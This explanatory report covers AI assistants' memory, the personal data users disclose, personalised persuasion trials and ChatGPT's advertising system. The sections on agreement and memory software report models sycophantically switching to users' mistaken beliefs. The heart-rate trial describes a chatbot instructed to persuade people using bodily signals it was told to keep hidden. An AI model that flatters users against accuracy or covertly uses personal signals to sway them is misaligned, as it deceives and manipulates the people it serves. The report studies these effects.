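A model often doesn't need to infer personal information, because users provide it in their messages. In the full, unfiltered set of donated histories, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of these messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mood or personality, 11% location and 6% money. Explicit statements of age (1.5%) and gender (0.3%) were rare, because people mostly reveal themselves through the details of what they need help with. Users also kept disclosing information at a fairly steady rate, with the first half of a history containing 52% of a user's disclosures on average.

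Only 1.5% of the messages with personal information included political views, or about one in 200 of all messages. Party affiliation was one of the few facts that made tailored political videos more persuasive, so most individual chats would be of little use to a campaign. A long chat history might still contain one or two remarks about the user's political views.

Estimates of how much people disclose to chatbots depend on who is studied and what counts as personal. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. About half of conversations on health and mental health contained personal data. People also disclosed more when they treated the chatbot as a companion.

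The share of conversations that contain personal health information depends on how that information is defined. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 conversations by the same 1,057 users and classed 21% as containing it. In the largest category, people had only mentioned their age, gender or job to give context to a question about health or fitness. The next largest covered diet, exercise and sleep. Descriptions of symptoms appeared in about 3.4% of all conversations, and sensitive conditions such as mental illness or drug use in about 1.7%. These last two groups are much smaller than the 21% total, but they include facts that few people would knowingly give to a shop.

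Users seem to know that what they tell chatbots is sensitive. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated it as more sensitive than the contents of their emails. On average, they did not expect their chats to stay private, yet many had discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT. Trials of assistants with memory can test whether people say more when they know the assistant will remember what they tell it.

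### From a remark to a stored fact

Memory systems keep only some of what users say, and what they keep is well suited to persuasion. Dash and colleagues found something about the user's state of mind in 52% of ChatGPT's memory entries. Of these entries, 73% recorded a desire, such as a preference or goal, 16% an intention and 14% an emotion. One entry stated that the user feared failure, particularly when making big career decisions, a kind of detail that a purchase history does not contain.

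The entries were mostly faithful to what users had written. A second language model classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though some of these entries may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been looking for a present for someone else. The check compared entries only with users' words, so it could not show whether those words were true of the user.

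A stricter test produced worse results. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list lasting facts about users from their conversations, then asked people to judge whether the conversations supported them. When the conversations were real instead of artificial, the judges found problems with an additional 22% of the facts. The researchers then sorted the doubtful cases by cause:

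- In 54%, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French.
- In 20%, the judges saw no evidence for the fact in the conversation.
- In 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. One fictional cover letter turned into five years of marketing experience.

ChatGPT may have done better because it was more selective. It created memories from only about 9% of the messages that Dash and colleagues examined, whereas the model in this experiment had to list everything it could find. Checking also helped in a small test with 250 facts. A second model flagged doubtful ones for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

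In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 artificially generated conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Real conversations are less tidy, which is a reason to be careful with these figures.

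Stored facts also go out of date. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with details altered to protect users, in which ChatGPT saved a temporary ailment as a lasting one. Someone who asks about a cough and an evening fever may recover within a week, but the saved memory still describes a persistent cough.

Even true facts about a user may be irrelevant to their current request. Zhang and colleagues gave people and models a new request with a list of facts about the user. People thought about 20% of the facts should affect the answer, whereas the models chose 40% to 60%. When models wrote answers using only facts that people had judged relevant, human judges rated 55% of these answers no better than generic ones. The judges were not the users, who might have rated the answers differently.

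### One customer in two records

Suppose Nadia has been a customer of a bicycle shop for three years and also talks to an AI assistant. The table shows what the shop and the assistant might each have stored about her.

| What a sender might want to know | The shop's CRM row | The assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| What has she bought? | City bike (€740), lights (€55), child's bike (€290) | Owns a city bike |
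| What does she want? | Not recorded | An electric bike for a 9 km commute |
| What is holding her back? | Not recorded | Fear of theft, and a heavy battery to carry upstairs |
| When might she buy? | Usually buys in spring | Before her office moves in January |
| What can she afford? | Has spent €1,085 in three years | About €1,500 |
| Do offers work on her? | Opened 3 of 20 emails, used 1 of 4 coupons | Not recorded |
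| What else might matter? | Probably a parent | Has a bad knee |

The shop can infer from its database row that Nadia spends modestly but regularly and sometimes uses a discount. It would probably send her a coupon in spring, and it has no reason to mention electric bikes. Someone with access to the assistant's memory could write to her in December about a €1,500 model with a light, removable battery and a good lock. The memory is a better source for tailoring messages because it contains her plan, doubts, deadline and budget.

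But some of the memory may be wrong. The bad knee could be her father's, if she once asked about exercises for him. The €1,500 may date from before an expensive car repair. She might have asked about electric bikes for an article in a staff newsletter, in which case all the personalisation in the December message is false. Purchases for other people can mislead the shop too, since the child's bike may have been a present for a niece. But Nadia certainly paid for that bike, while the memory contains things she may only have considered.

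The records also differ in how they get corrected. If Nadia buys an electric bike from the shop, its database records the purchase automatically, but the assistant may keep recommending electric bikes until she mentions that she has one. If she buys the bike elsewhere, neither record will show it unless she mentions it.

Like the bookseller's database, both records leave out how the customer responds to different arguments. The assistant has recorded that she worries about theft, which suggests an argument about locks, but that worry may not decide whether she buys.

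### Predicting arguments from a person's history

The most direct test of whether a person's writing can fill this gap comes from *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (January 2026). Its data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Authors mark the comments that changed their mind. The researchers collected 1,676 posts by people who had at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit, and whose post had attracted both successful and unsuccessful replies. The system has to predict which replies succeeded:

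1. One language model reads the post and writes a search query about its author. For a post on health policy, the query might ask whether the author values individual freedom over collective benefit.
2. Search software finds the author's earlier posts and comments that best match the query.
3. A second model condenses these into a short profile of the traits that may matter in this discussion.
4. A third model receives the profile, the post and one reply. It plays the part of the author and answers whether the reply would change its mind.

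Nobody had labelled which parts of a history were useful, so the researchers judged usefulness by the accuracy of the predictions. They trained the second model to prefer profiles that led to correct predictions. They then scored each old post by how accurate the predictions were when the profile included it, and trained the first model to write queries that found high-scoring posts.

The table shows results for three versions of the third model. "Ranking" is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen successful reply above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 50%.

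| Predicting model | F1 without history | F1 with history | Ranking without history | Ranking with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 56.8% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 64.2% | 63.0% |

The researchers emphasise the rise in F1 from 0.33 to 0.47, but the ranking figures are more relevant to persuasion because a sender has to choose between arguments. F1 can improve just because a model predicts success more or less often, even if it gets no better at telling good replies from bad. Adding history improved the ranking by about 3 percentage points for the larger Llama model and 5 for the smaller one, and slightly worsened it for GPT-4o mini. The test set was small, with 168 posts by 69 people.

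Supplying more history without selecting from it did not help. The larger Llama model had an F1 of 0.37 when given an author's ten latest posts and comments, but 0.26 when given the latest 500, which was below its score with no history. Old posts on the same topic were more common among the low-scoring material than the high-scoring, so the most obviously relevant posts were not the most useful. A memory system that looks up facts by their similarity to the user's question may therefore miss the ones that matter for persuasion.

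Scores for how useful each old post was barely correlated across the three models (−0.01 to 0.08), which casts doubt on what the system had learned. A post that revealed something real about what persuades its author should have helped all three models at least a little. Much of the scoring may reflect chance or the peculiarities of each model.

The data also come from ordinary discussions, not a randomised trial. People chose which posts to answer and what to say, and the posters had asked for counterarguments, which few users of an assistant do. A person's history may also show that they change their mind easily, which would improve the predictions without revealing which argument suits them, much as the phone company's estimates showed whom to text but not what to say.

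Simulations suggest a larger benefit from personal data than research with real people does. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten language models try to persuade simulated people, each played by another model following a written profile. When the persuaders could read the profile, their average persuasion score rose by 18%. But the profile was also the script for the simulated person's behaviour, so it was bound to be more informative than any record of a real person. A language model also awarded the scores. In a small check with five human participants and 50 conversations, scores with real people and with their simulated versions correlated at only about 0.45. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal data about real people, the relative gain was about 5%.

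## Trials of assistants that remember and adapt to their users

Simulated users can't show how people react to an assistant that remembers information about them from one day to the next, and most trials with real people last a single session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial at Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, asking for advice about their relationships. Each day had a set topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

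### Survey profiles and memory

Everyone began with a survey that typically took 26 minutes. It covered age, income, job, personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- In the control group, the model started every session with no information about the person.
- In the survey group, the model received a plain-English description of the person, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from their survey answers.
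- In the memory group, the model received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, updated at the end of each day.

The survey profile resembles a marketing profile because it describes people in standard categories and exists before the first contact. It is much fuller than most companies' records, and probably more accurate because people supplied the information themselves. The memory consists of data from conversations, and it was empty on the first day.

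In both personalised groups, the researchers told the model to work relevant details into its answers subtly, without revealing that it had a profile or summary. People noticed the personalisation anyway. They rated the model as more personal than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with the survey profile. Researchers call this measure d and conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

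The model's instructions were to help people explore the day's topic. It had no product to sell, no position to defend and no persuasive goal set by a third party. The trial can therefore show whether personalisation makes people more receptive to an assistant, but not how much an advertiser or campaign could achieve with the same information.

### Closeness, suggestions and disclosure

The table compares each personalised group with the control group.

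| Outcome | Survey profile | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model (7-point scale) | +0.06, not detectable | +0.03, not detectable |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.17, not detectable | +0.12, not detectable |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.28, not detectable | +0.48 (d = 0.17) |
| Would act on today's advice, first session (7-point scale) | −0.39 (d = −0.41) | −0.34 (d = −0.35) |

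People in all three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed, and rated it as more competent and more useful. None of these ratings rose detectably faster with personalisation, so the time people spent with the model seems to have mattered more than the information it had about them.

The figures for suggestions come from a task after the last session. People had to think of up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They earned 10 cents for each physically possible use, with a $2 bonus if all their uses were possible. An assistant window offered 20 ready-made suggestions. Half were plausible, such as opening a phone's SIM card tray, and half were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so memory could only have affected how readily people took suggestions from an assistant, not how persuasive the suggestions themselves were.

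People in the memory group accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, with a margin of error from roughly 0.06 to 0.90. This is weak evidence because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined. They had also planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.30 standard deviations, nearly twice the size of this one. The memory group accepted only 0.2 more plausible suggestions than the survey group, which is well within the margin of error, so this doesn't show that memory works better than a survey profile.

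Accepting plausible suggestions was also sensible, because each one earned money. The researchers were mainly looking for over-reliance, which would have led participants to accept more impossible suggestions, and they found no sign of it. The plausible suggestions are more relevant to a seller, however, because most recommended products work as intended and the seller's problem is getting the customer to choose a particular one.

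Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The researchers used a language model to count the opinions, feelings, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count rose from session to session in every group, but it rose about 60% faster in the memory group than in the control group. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. Over all five days, the average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

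Yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than other participants did. They may have disclosed more without noticing, or the extra details may have been too minor to make a conversation feel intimate. If the effect is real, memory gives an assistant more to remember, because returning to yesterday's story encourages the user to continue it. A customer database doesn't affect what customers tell the company in this way. Nobody learned which group they were in until afterwards, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people know from the start that an assistant will remember them.

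### Why people were less willing to take personalised advice

Apart from how personal the model seemed, the largest difference between the groups is the lower willingness to act on advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may reflect reactance, which personal details in advertisements can also provoke. People may find it presumptuous when a model they have just started using seems to have information about them.

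That explanation could apply to the survey group, but not to the memory group, because on the first day the model had no earlier session to remember and knew no more about these people than about the control group. The two personalised groups did share instructions that told the model to avoid generic answers "because you know so much about the user", which was untrue in the memory group's first session. The model may have tried to sound personal by reading too much into people's first few messages. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may explain the result.

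The published instructions also differ in that only the personalised versions told the model to match the user's tone and avoid dramatic language. Any of these differences could have made the advice less appealing.

In the memory group's first session, the model had the instruction to personalise but no profile, so the session was an accidental placebo test. It suggests that the instruction alone can change people's reactions by about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups' instructions differed on all five days, so later differences between the groups, including those in disclosure and plausible suggestions, may not come entirely from memory. A better control group would have had the same instructions as the memory group and a memory that stayed empty.

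The gap in willingness to act on advice narrowed during the week. The published estimates imply that by the fifth day it was less than half its original size in the survey group and about three-quarters of that size in the memory group. People may get used to a manner that puts them off at first, which is a reason not to judge a remembering assistant on a single session.

Five days of advice also left people more comfortable asking the chatbot about personal issues than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, after allowing for their earlier attitudes. The survey group was a partial exception, because its members were more comfortable than the control group with asking an expert, by 0.30 points on a 7-point scale. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model using a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a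 person and so becomes an easier substitute for one. If they are right, memory could increase an assistant's influence indirectly, because users who consult fewer people hear fewer competing opinions.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested memory over a longer period. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They mainly studied what happens when a model behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user's life.

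The researchers controlled how warm or formal the model's replies were with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. Adding more of it made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. Users could not easily override it by asking the model to behave differently, as they could with a written instruction. Each participant got one of five settings. Half of the participants also got a model with memory, in the form of daily and weekly summaries of their conversations. Half discussed emotional topics, and the other half British politics.

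The table shows the effect of memory beside the effect of relationship-seeking, which is the difference between the warmer and colder settings. All figures are in percentage points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Memory | Relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | No detectable effect | +7.4 |
| How likeable the model was | No detectable effect | +5.4 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
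| AI assistants seem conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Memory also had no detectable effect on how helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health, even though they noticed it. When asked whether the model remembered earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for people whose model did not.

Warmth also made the model seem to remember more than it did. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them. An assistant's manner can therefore create some of the impression of being known, without any data about the user. Similarly, some of the German bookseller's letters did as well when they were written for another segment.

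Most people preferred moderate warmth to the warmest setting. On the first day, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. People also became sadder about parting from the model each week, and this sadness grew faster with warmer models. A company that ran only short trials would overestimate how much people will go on liking a warm assistant, and might miss their growing attachment to it.

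Both trials found that memory barely changes how much people like a model or feel attached to it, although it makes the model seem slightly more like a friend. Neither result settles whether memory makes a model more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues collected relevant data by having participants talk with the model each week about a moral dilemma and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. They are keeping those results for a separate paper.

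### Agreement as a route to influence

An assistant can influence users without persuading them to adopt somebody else's position. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Because the assistant seems independent, its agreement may make a user more confident in a mistaken belief or lead them to go ahead with a doubtful purchase.

Warmth and sycophancy seem connected. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector on standard measures of sycophancy, scores rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than those in the month-long trial.

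Memory is another cause, because it can supply opinions for the model to agree with. Dash and colleagues found that about one in 18 of the ChatGPT memories they examined recorded a belief, and that 43% of the people with any memories had at least one that did.

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 real users to measure how often models gave overly agreeable answers when given different kinds of information about those users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with a real user, so part of the effect may come from the longer input. The models also adopted users' viewpoints, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately.

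### How memory software keeps the mistake and loses the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the point at which memory goes wrong. Their test has three steps:

1. One language model plays a user who holds a plausible but mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. Another plays the assistant, and the two talk about it.
2. Commercial memory software reads the conversation and stores short notes.
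3. In a new conversation, the model under test receives the notes with a multiple-choice question on the same subject.

The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any earlier conversation. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which it switched to the user's mistaken answer. For comparison, they also gave the model the full earlier conversation instead of the notes. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with three memory products.

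| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes had much more influence than the conversation they came from, although they were far shorter. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes totalling 47 tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar increase, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

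The likely reason is that some memory software stores what the user said and drops what the assistant replied. Further tests on moral dilemmas varied whether the assistant in the first conversation supported or criticised the user's mistake. With Zep, criticism lowered the sycophancy rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, the rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism and took back the claim. Mem0 had evidently recorded the user's change of mind but not the assistant's objections.

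A stored note can therefore accurately record what the user said and still be misleading. This problem differs from those that affect customer databases, such as merging two people's records, and is easier to fix. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation or by summarising the history as a whole.

The figures for moral dilemmas probably overstate the problem, because a model with a note about the user's moral principles might reasonably take them as a guide to the answer the user wants. However, the researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree. The figures for science and medicine, where there is a right answer, are much lower.

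Other models do worse on facts, however. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a memory containing a common misconception before a neutral question. One example was a memory that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the misconception rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 49.1% to 30.6% even when it received the whole past dialogue. GPT-5.2 had coped well with full conversations, so how much a memory misleads a model probably depends on the model as well as the memory software.

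Xiang and colleagues also test whether models let a preference override evidence. In one example, a model should not rank a laptop the user likes above one with better specifications. An assistant that made this mistake would favour brands the user already knows, even if nobody had paid for the recommendation. It would help a brand keep existing customers but do little to win new ones.

### Advisers and debating partners

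User profiles don't always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with invented user profiles that included traits such as age, education, intelligence and personality. It divided sycophancy into emotional support, such as validating the user's feelings, and giving way on substance, such as accepting the user's account of a problem or abandoning a position under pressure.

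Profiles generally increased emotional support. Their effect on substance depended on the model's role:

| Role of the model | Effect of a profile on substance |
|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | Questioned the user's account of the problem more often |
| Judging whether the user was in the wrong | No detectable change |
| Debating with the user | Became more open to the user's position |
| Answering factual questions | No consistent increase in sycophancy |

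In longer, ten-round debates, which used only one model, the model gave up its position more often when its opponent argued from personal traits and made-up experiences. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a profile strengthens whatever behaviour fits the role. An adviser can use someone's traits to offer a different diagnosis, while a debating partner has more reason to look for common ground.

Differences in what the profiles contained may explain why this seems to conflict with the results for memory systems. Bensal and colleagues' notes recorded what the user believed about the question at issue. Kelley and Riedl's profiles described the user's character and circumstances and gave no opinion to agree with. They were also drawn at random from a pool of 500, so they did not describe the people who had written the questions. This suggests that a stored opinion is more likely to produce agreement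 than a stored trait, though an assistant's memory can contain both.

All four of these studies of sycophancy measured what models wrote, not what people did after reading it. Bensal and colleagues simulated their users, as did Kelley and Riedl, while Jain and Park used real people's conversations. Cheng and colleagues studied the effects on people in separate experiments, which Kelley and Riedl summarise. Sycophantic answers made people surer that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. Those experiments concern sycophancy in general and don't show how much a memory would add to these effects.

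### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Profiles and memories change slowly, but an assistant connected to a watch or headset can receive data about a user's body during the conversation. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports a field study of a stress-management chatbot, one version of which remembered measurements from a wearable device and mentioned them in conversation. People who used this version wrote more about their bodies (d = 0.56), but not detectably more about distress or emotions. Some praised the memory, and one said it saved them from having to explain how they felt.

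*Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, reports a trial in which a chatbot used such signals to persuade people who didn't know it was using them. The researchers recruited 24 people through a university and gave them virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person rated 20 statements about subjects such as education and social media, and chose four on which they had a clear opinion. They then had four spoken conversations of 6 to 8 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions in replies of at most two sentences.

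In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting levels. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Everyone had one conversation of each kind before learning about the sensing and one of each afterwards.

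| Outcome | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before people knew (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Conversations in which opinion moved towards the model, all four rounds | 12 of 46 (26%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |

Opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a scale from 1 to 7 when it had the signals. This equals 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error from about 1 to 18. That would be more than the 8.5 points Hackenburg and colleagues measured for an entire persuasive conversation without personal data. Two rough bodily signals seem unlikely to add so much, and the experiment had only 24 people, so any true effect is more likely to be near the bottom of that margin of error.

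After people learned about the sensing, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer detectable. The shift in their opinions showed no similar drop, though 24 people are too few to rule one out. That result would fit the experiments in which warnings failed to cancel the advantage of matched political advertisements. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice might explain the lower ratings in the second half. Knowing about the sensing also didn't help people recognise it, and one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

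As in the DeepMind trial, the personalised version differed from the other in its instructions as well as its data. In a preliminary test, judges saw adaptation to the person's emotions in nearly every reply when the model had both the instructions and the signals, but in only 15% of replies when it had the instructions alone and 3% when it had the signals alone. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote, but it may still have misread people's feelings, because a faster heartbeat can mean anger, interest or discomfort with the headset.

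A simpler explanation is that a model that makes more statements and asks fewer questions may be more persuasive whoever is listening. In the conversation logs, an average of 68% of the model's replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it did not. To test this explanation, researchers could give the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from the style of argument rather than from adapting to the user, and a company could get it without using sensors.

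## Advertising in ChatGPT: customer lists meet conversation data

Unlike the assistants in those trials, which had nothing to sell, ChatGPT has carried advertisements since 9 February 2026. OpenAI first showed them to American adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan, and by August had also launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). On 31 August the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion, which is what it would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent rate. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was at most a dollar a year for each of them, although many used plans without advertisements or lived in countries that didn't have them yet. At the end of October the advertisements reached 26 more countries,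 as Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

An advertising business inside an assistant could affect which ads a user sees, what they say, and what the assistant answers. OpenAI treats these three very differently.

| What could change | What OpenAI does in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which advertisement appears | An auction decides, using the conversation and sometimes the user's history |
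| What the advertisement says | Software can adapt the text to the conversation unless the advertiser opts out |
| What ChatGPT answers | OpenAI says advertising has no influence |

### How the system chooses an advertisement

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, and its other published descriptions set out roughly the following process:

1. The advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image and a link. It also writes "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product may be relevant.
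2. It sets the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand views. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click.
3. When somebody uses ChatGPT, a specially built language model works out what they want from several turns of the conversation, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
4. The system compares this with the hints, the advertisement and the page it links to. If the user's settings allow, it also considers past chats and memory.
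5. An auction weighs each advertiser's bid by relevance, and the winning advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label.

Context hints are looser than the keywords that advertisers buy on search engines. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes how the news site 404 Media tested the system with two advertisements warning users that ChatGPT isn't private. The site used its hint to ask for people interested in privacy or current technology, and OpenAI's software then had to determine which conversations matched.

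OpenAI calls the auction a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but does not give the formula in its guide. In the usual form of such an auction, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

price = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Nadia, the invented customer, wants an electric bike. A chain of bicycle shops bids $3 per click and has a relevance of 0.9 to her question, for a score of 2.70. An insurer selling theft cover bids $5 but has a relevance of only 0.5, for a score of 2.50. The chain wins and pays 2.50/0.9, or $2.78, if she clicks. If the system also considers a stored memory that she worries about theft, the insurer's relevance rises to 0.6 and its score to 3.00, so she sees the insurer's advertisement instead, even though the wording of both advertisements is unchanged.

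OpenAI says that its advertising system considers expected outcomes as well as relevance, and many advertisers now pay the company to find people likely to buy. The system could therefore show two advertisements to different kinds of people, a problem known on Facebook as divergent delivery. Unless OpenAI assigns the advertisements to users at random, a difference in their results could be due to the audiences rather than the advertisements.

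According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements don't appear near discussions of personal health, mental health or politics, and OpenAI doesn't accept political advertising. It also doesn't show advertisements to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. A political campaign therefore can't currently buy advertisements in ChatGPT to repeat the experiments on political microtargeting. But rules about where advertisements appear don't by themselves stop a remembered health problem from affecting which advertisements somebody sees beside a chat about holidays.

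### Where past chats count

In its first announcement, which described a test in the United States, OpenAI said it matched advertisements to the topic of the current chat, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. Personalised advertisements are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Elsewhere, the information used to match advertisements depends on two switches in the user's settings.

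| User's situation | Current chat | Past interactions with advertisements | Past chats and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | Used | Used | Used |
| Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | Used | Used | Not used |
| Personalisation off | Used | Not used | Not used |
| EEA or Switzerland | Used | Not used | Not used |

The system can always use a person's general location and language. Temporary Chats have no advertisements. Users of the free plan can also turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as making images.

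Remembered facts can also reach the advertising system through the current chat. When personalisation is on, the system may read that chat, "including personalized model responses". If ChatGPT mentions Nadia's bad knee from memory, that reply becomes part of the text used to choose an advertisement. This matters most for users who have turned off the use of past chats but left personalisation on, because ChatGPT's answers could still expose remembered facts to the advertising system.

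OpenAI's help page gives no legal reason for the European exception, but data protection law is the likely explanation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in the rest of the EEA, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Facebook that a company's commercial interest in personalised advertising did not entitle it to use people's data for it without their consent. The law is stricter about information on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, all of which people discuss with chatbots. Choosing an advertisement from the current question alone requires much less personal data.

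But the law does not fully explain which countries OpenAI treats as exceptions. Switzerland isn't bound by the GDPR and has its own data protection law, yet OpenAI groups it with the EEA. The UK kept most of the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, but OpenAI does not list it as an exception. British courts aren't bound by the 2023 ruling, which may make personalised advertising less risky there. British users have a right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing.

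Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In one of Meta's examples, someone who chats about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements. At launch, the policy did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Unlike ChatGPT users, Meta AI users elsewhere had no separate setting to keep chats on other subjects out of advertising.

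The two companies also start from different data. Meta adds chats to years of records on what people like, follow and click, so a remark about hiking may only confirm an interest its system had already predicted. OpenAI has fewer such records but can show an advertisement while the user is still thinking about the purchase. Meta's method resembles retargeting more than OpenAI's does.

### Uploading a customer list

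Advertisers can also bring their own data. An advertiser can upload a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT accounts to create a "custom audience". Cox reported in October that advertisers could upload the identifiers of Android phones too. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* describes three uses for these audiences:

- **Inclusion.** Only people on the list can see the campaign.
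- **Exclusion.** People on the list can't see it, which lets a company avoid advertising to recent buyers.
- **Bid adjustment.** The advertiser multiplies its maximum bid by between 0.1 and 10 when the user is on the list.

Bid adjustments show most clearly how a customer database and a conversation combine. Suppose the bicycle chain has Nadia on its customer list and doubles its bid for everyone on that list. Its score rises from 2.70 to 5.40, so it beats the insurer's 3.00 and pays 3.00/0.9, or $3.33, for her click. The conversation makes both advertisements eligible and ChatGPT's memory of her favours the insurer, but the chain wins because its sales records identify her as a customer.

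OpenAI requires a customer list to match at least 25,000 users and recommends 100,000 or more. A single bicycle shop would rarely have enough customers. If an advertiser combines lists, the audience left after exclusions must also reach 25,000, so the advertiser can't subtract one list from another to isolate a few people. Cox reported that advertisers could still use smaller lists for exclusion, but according to OpenAI's help page, the minimum applies to all three uses.

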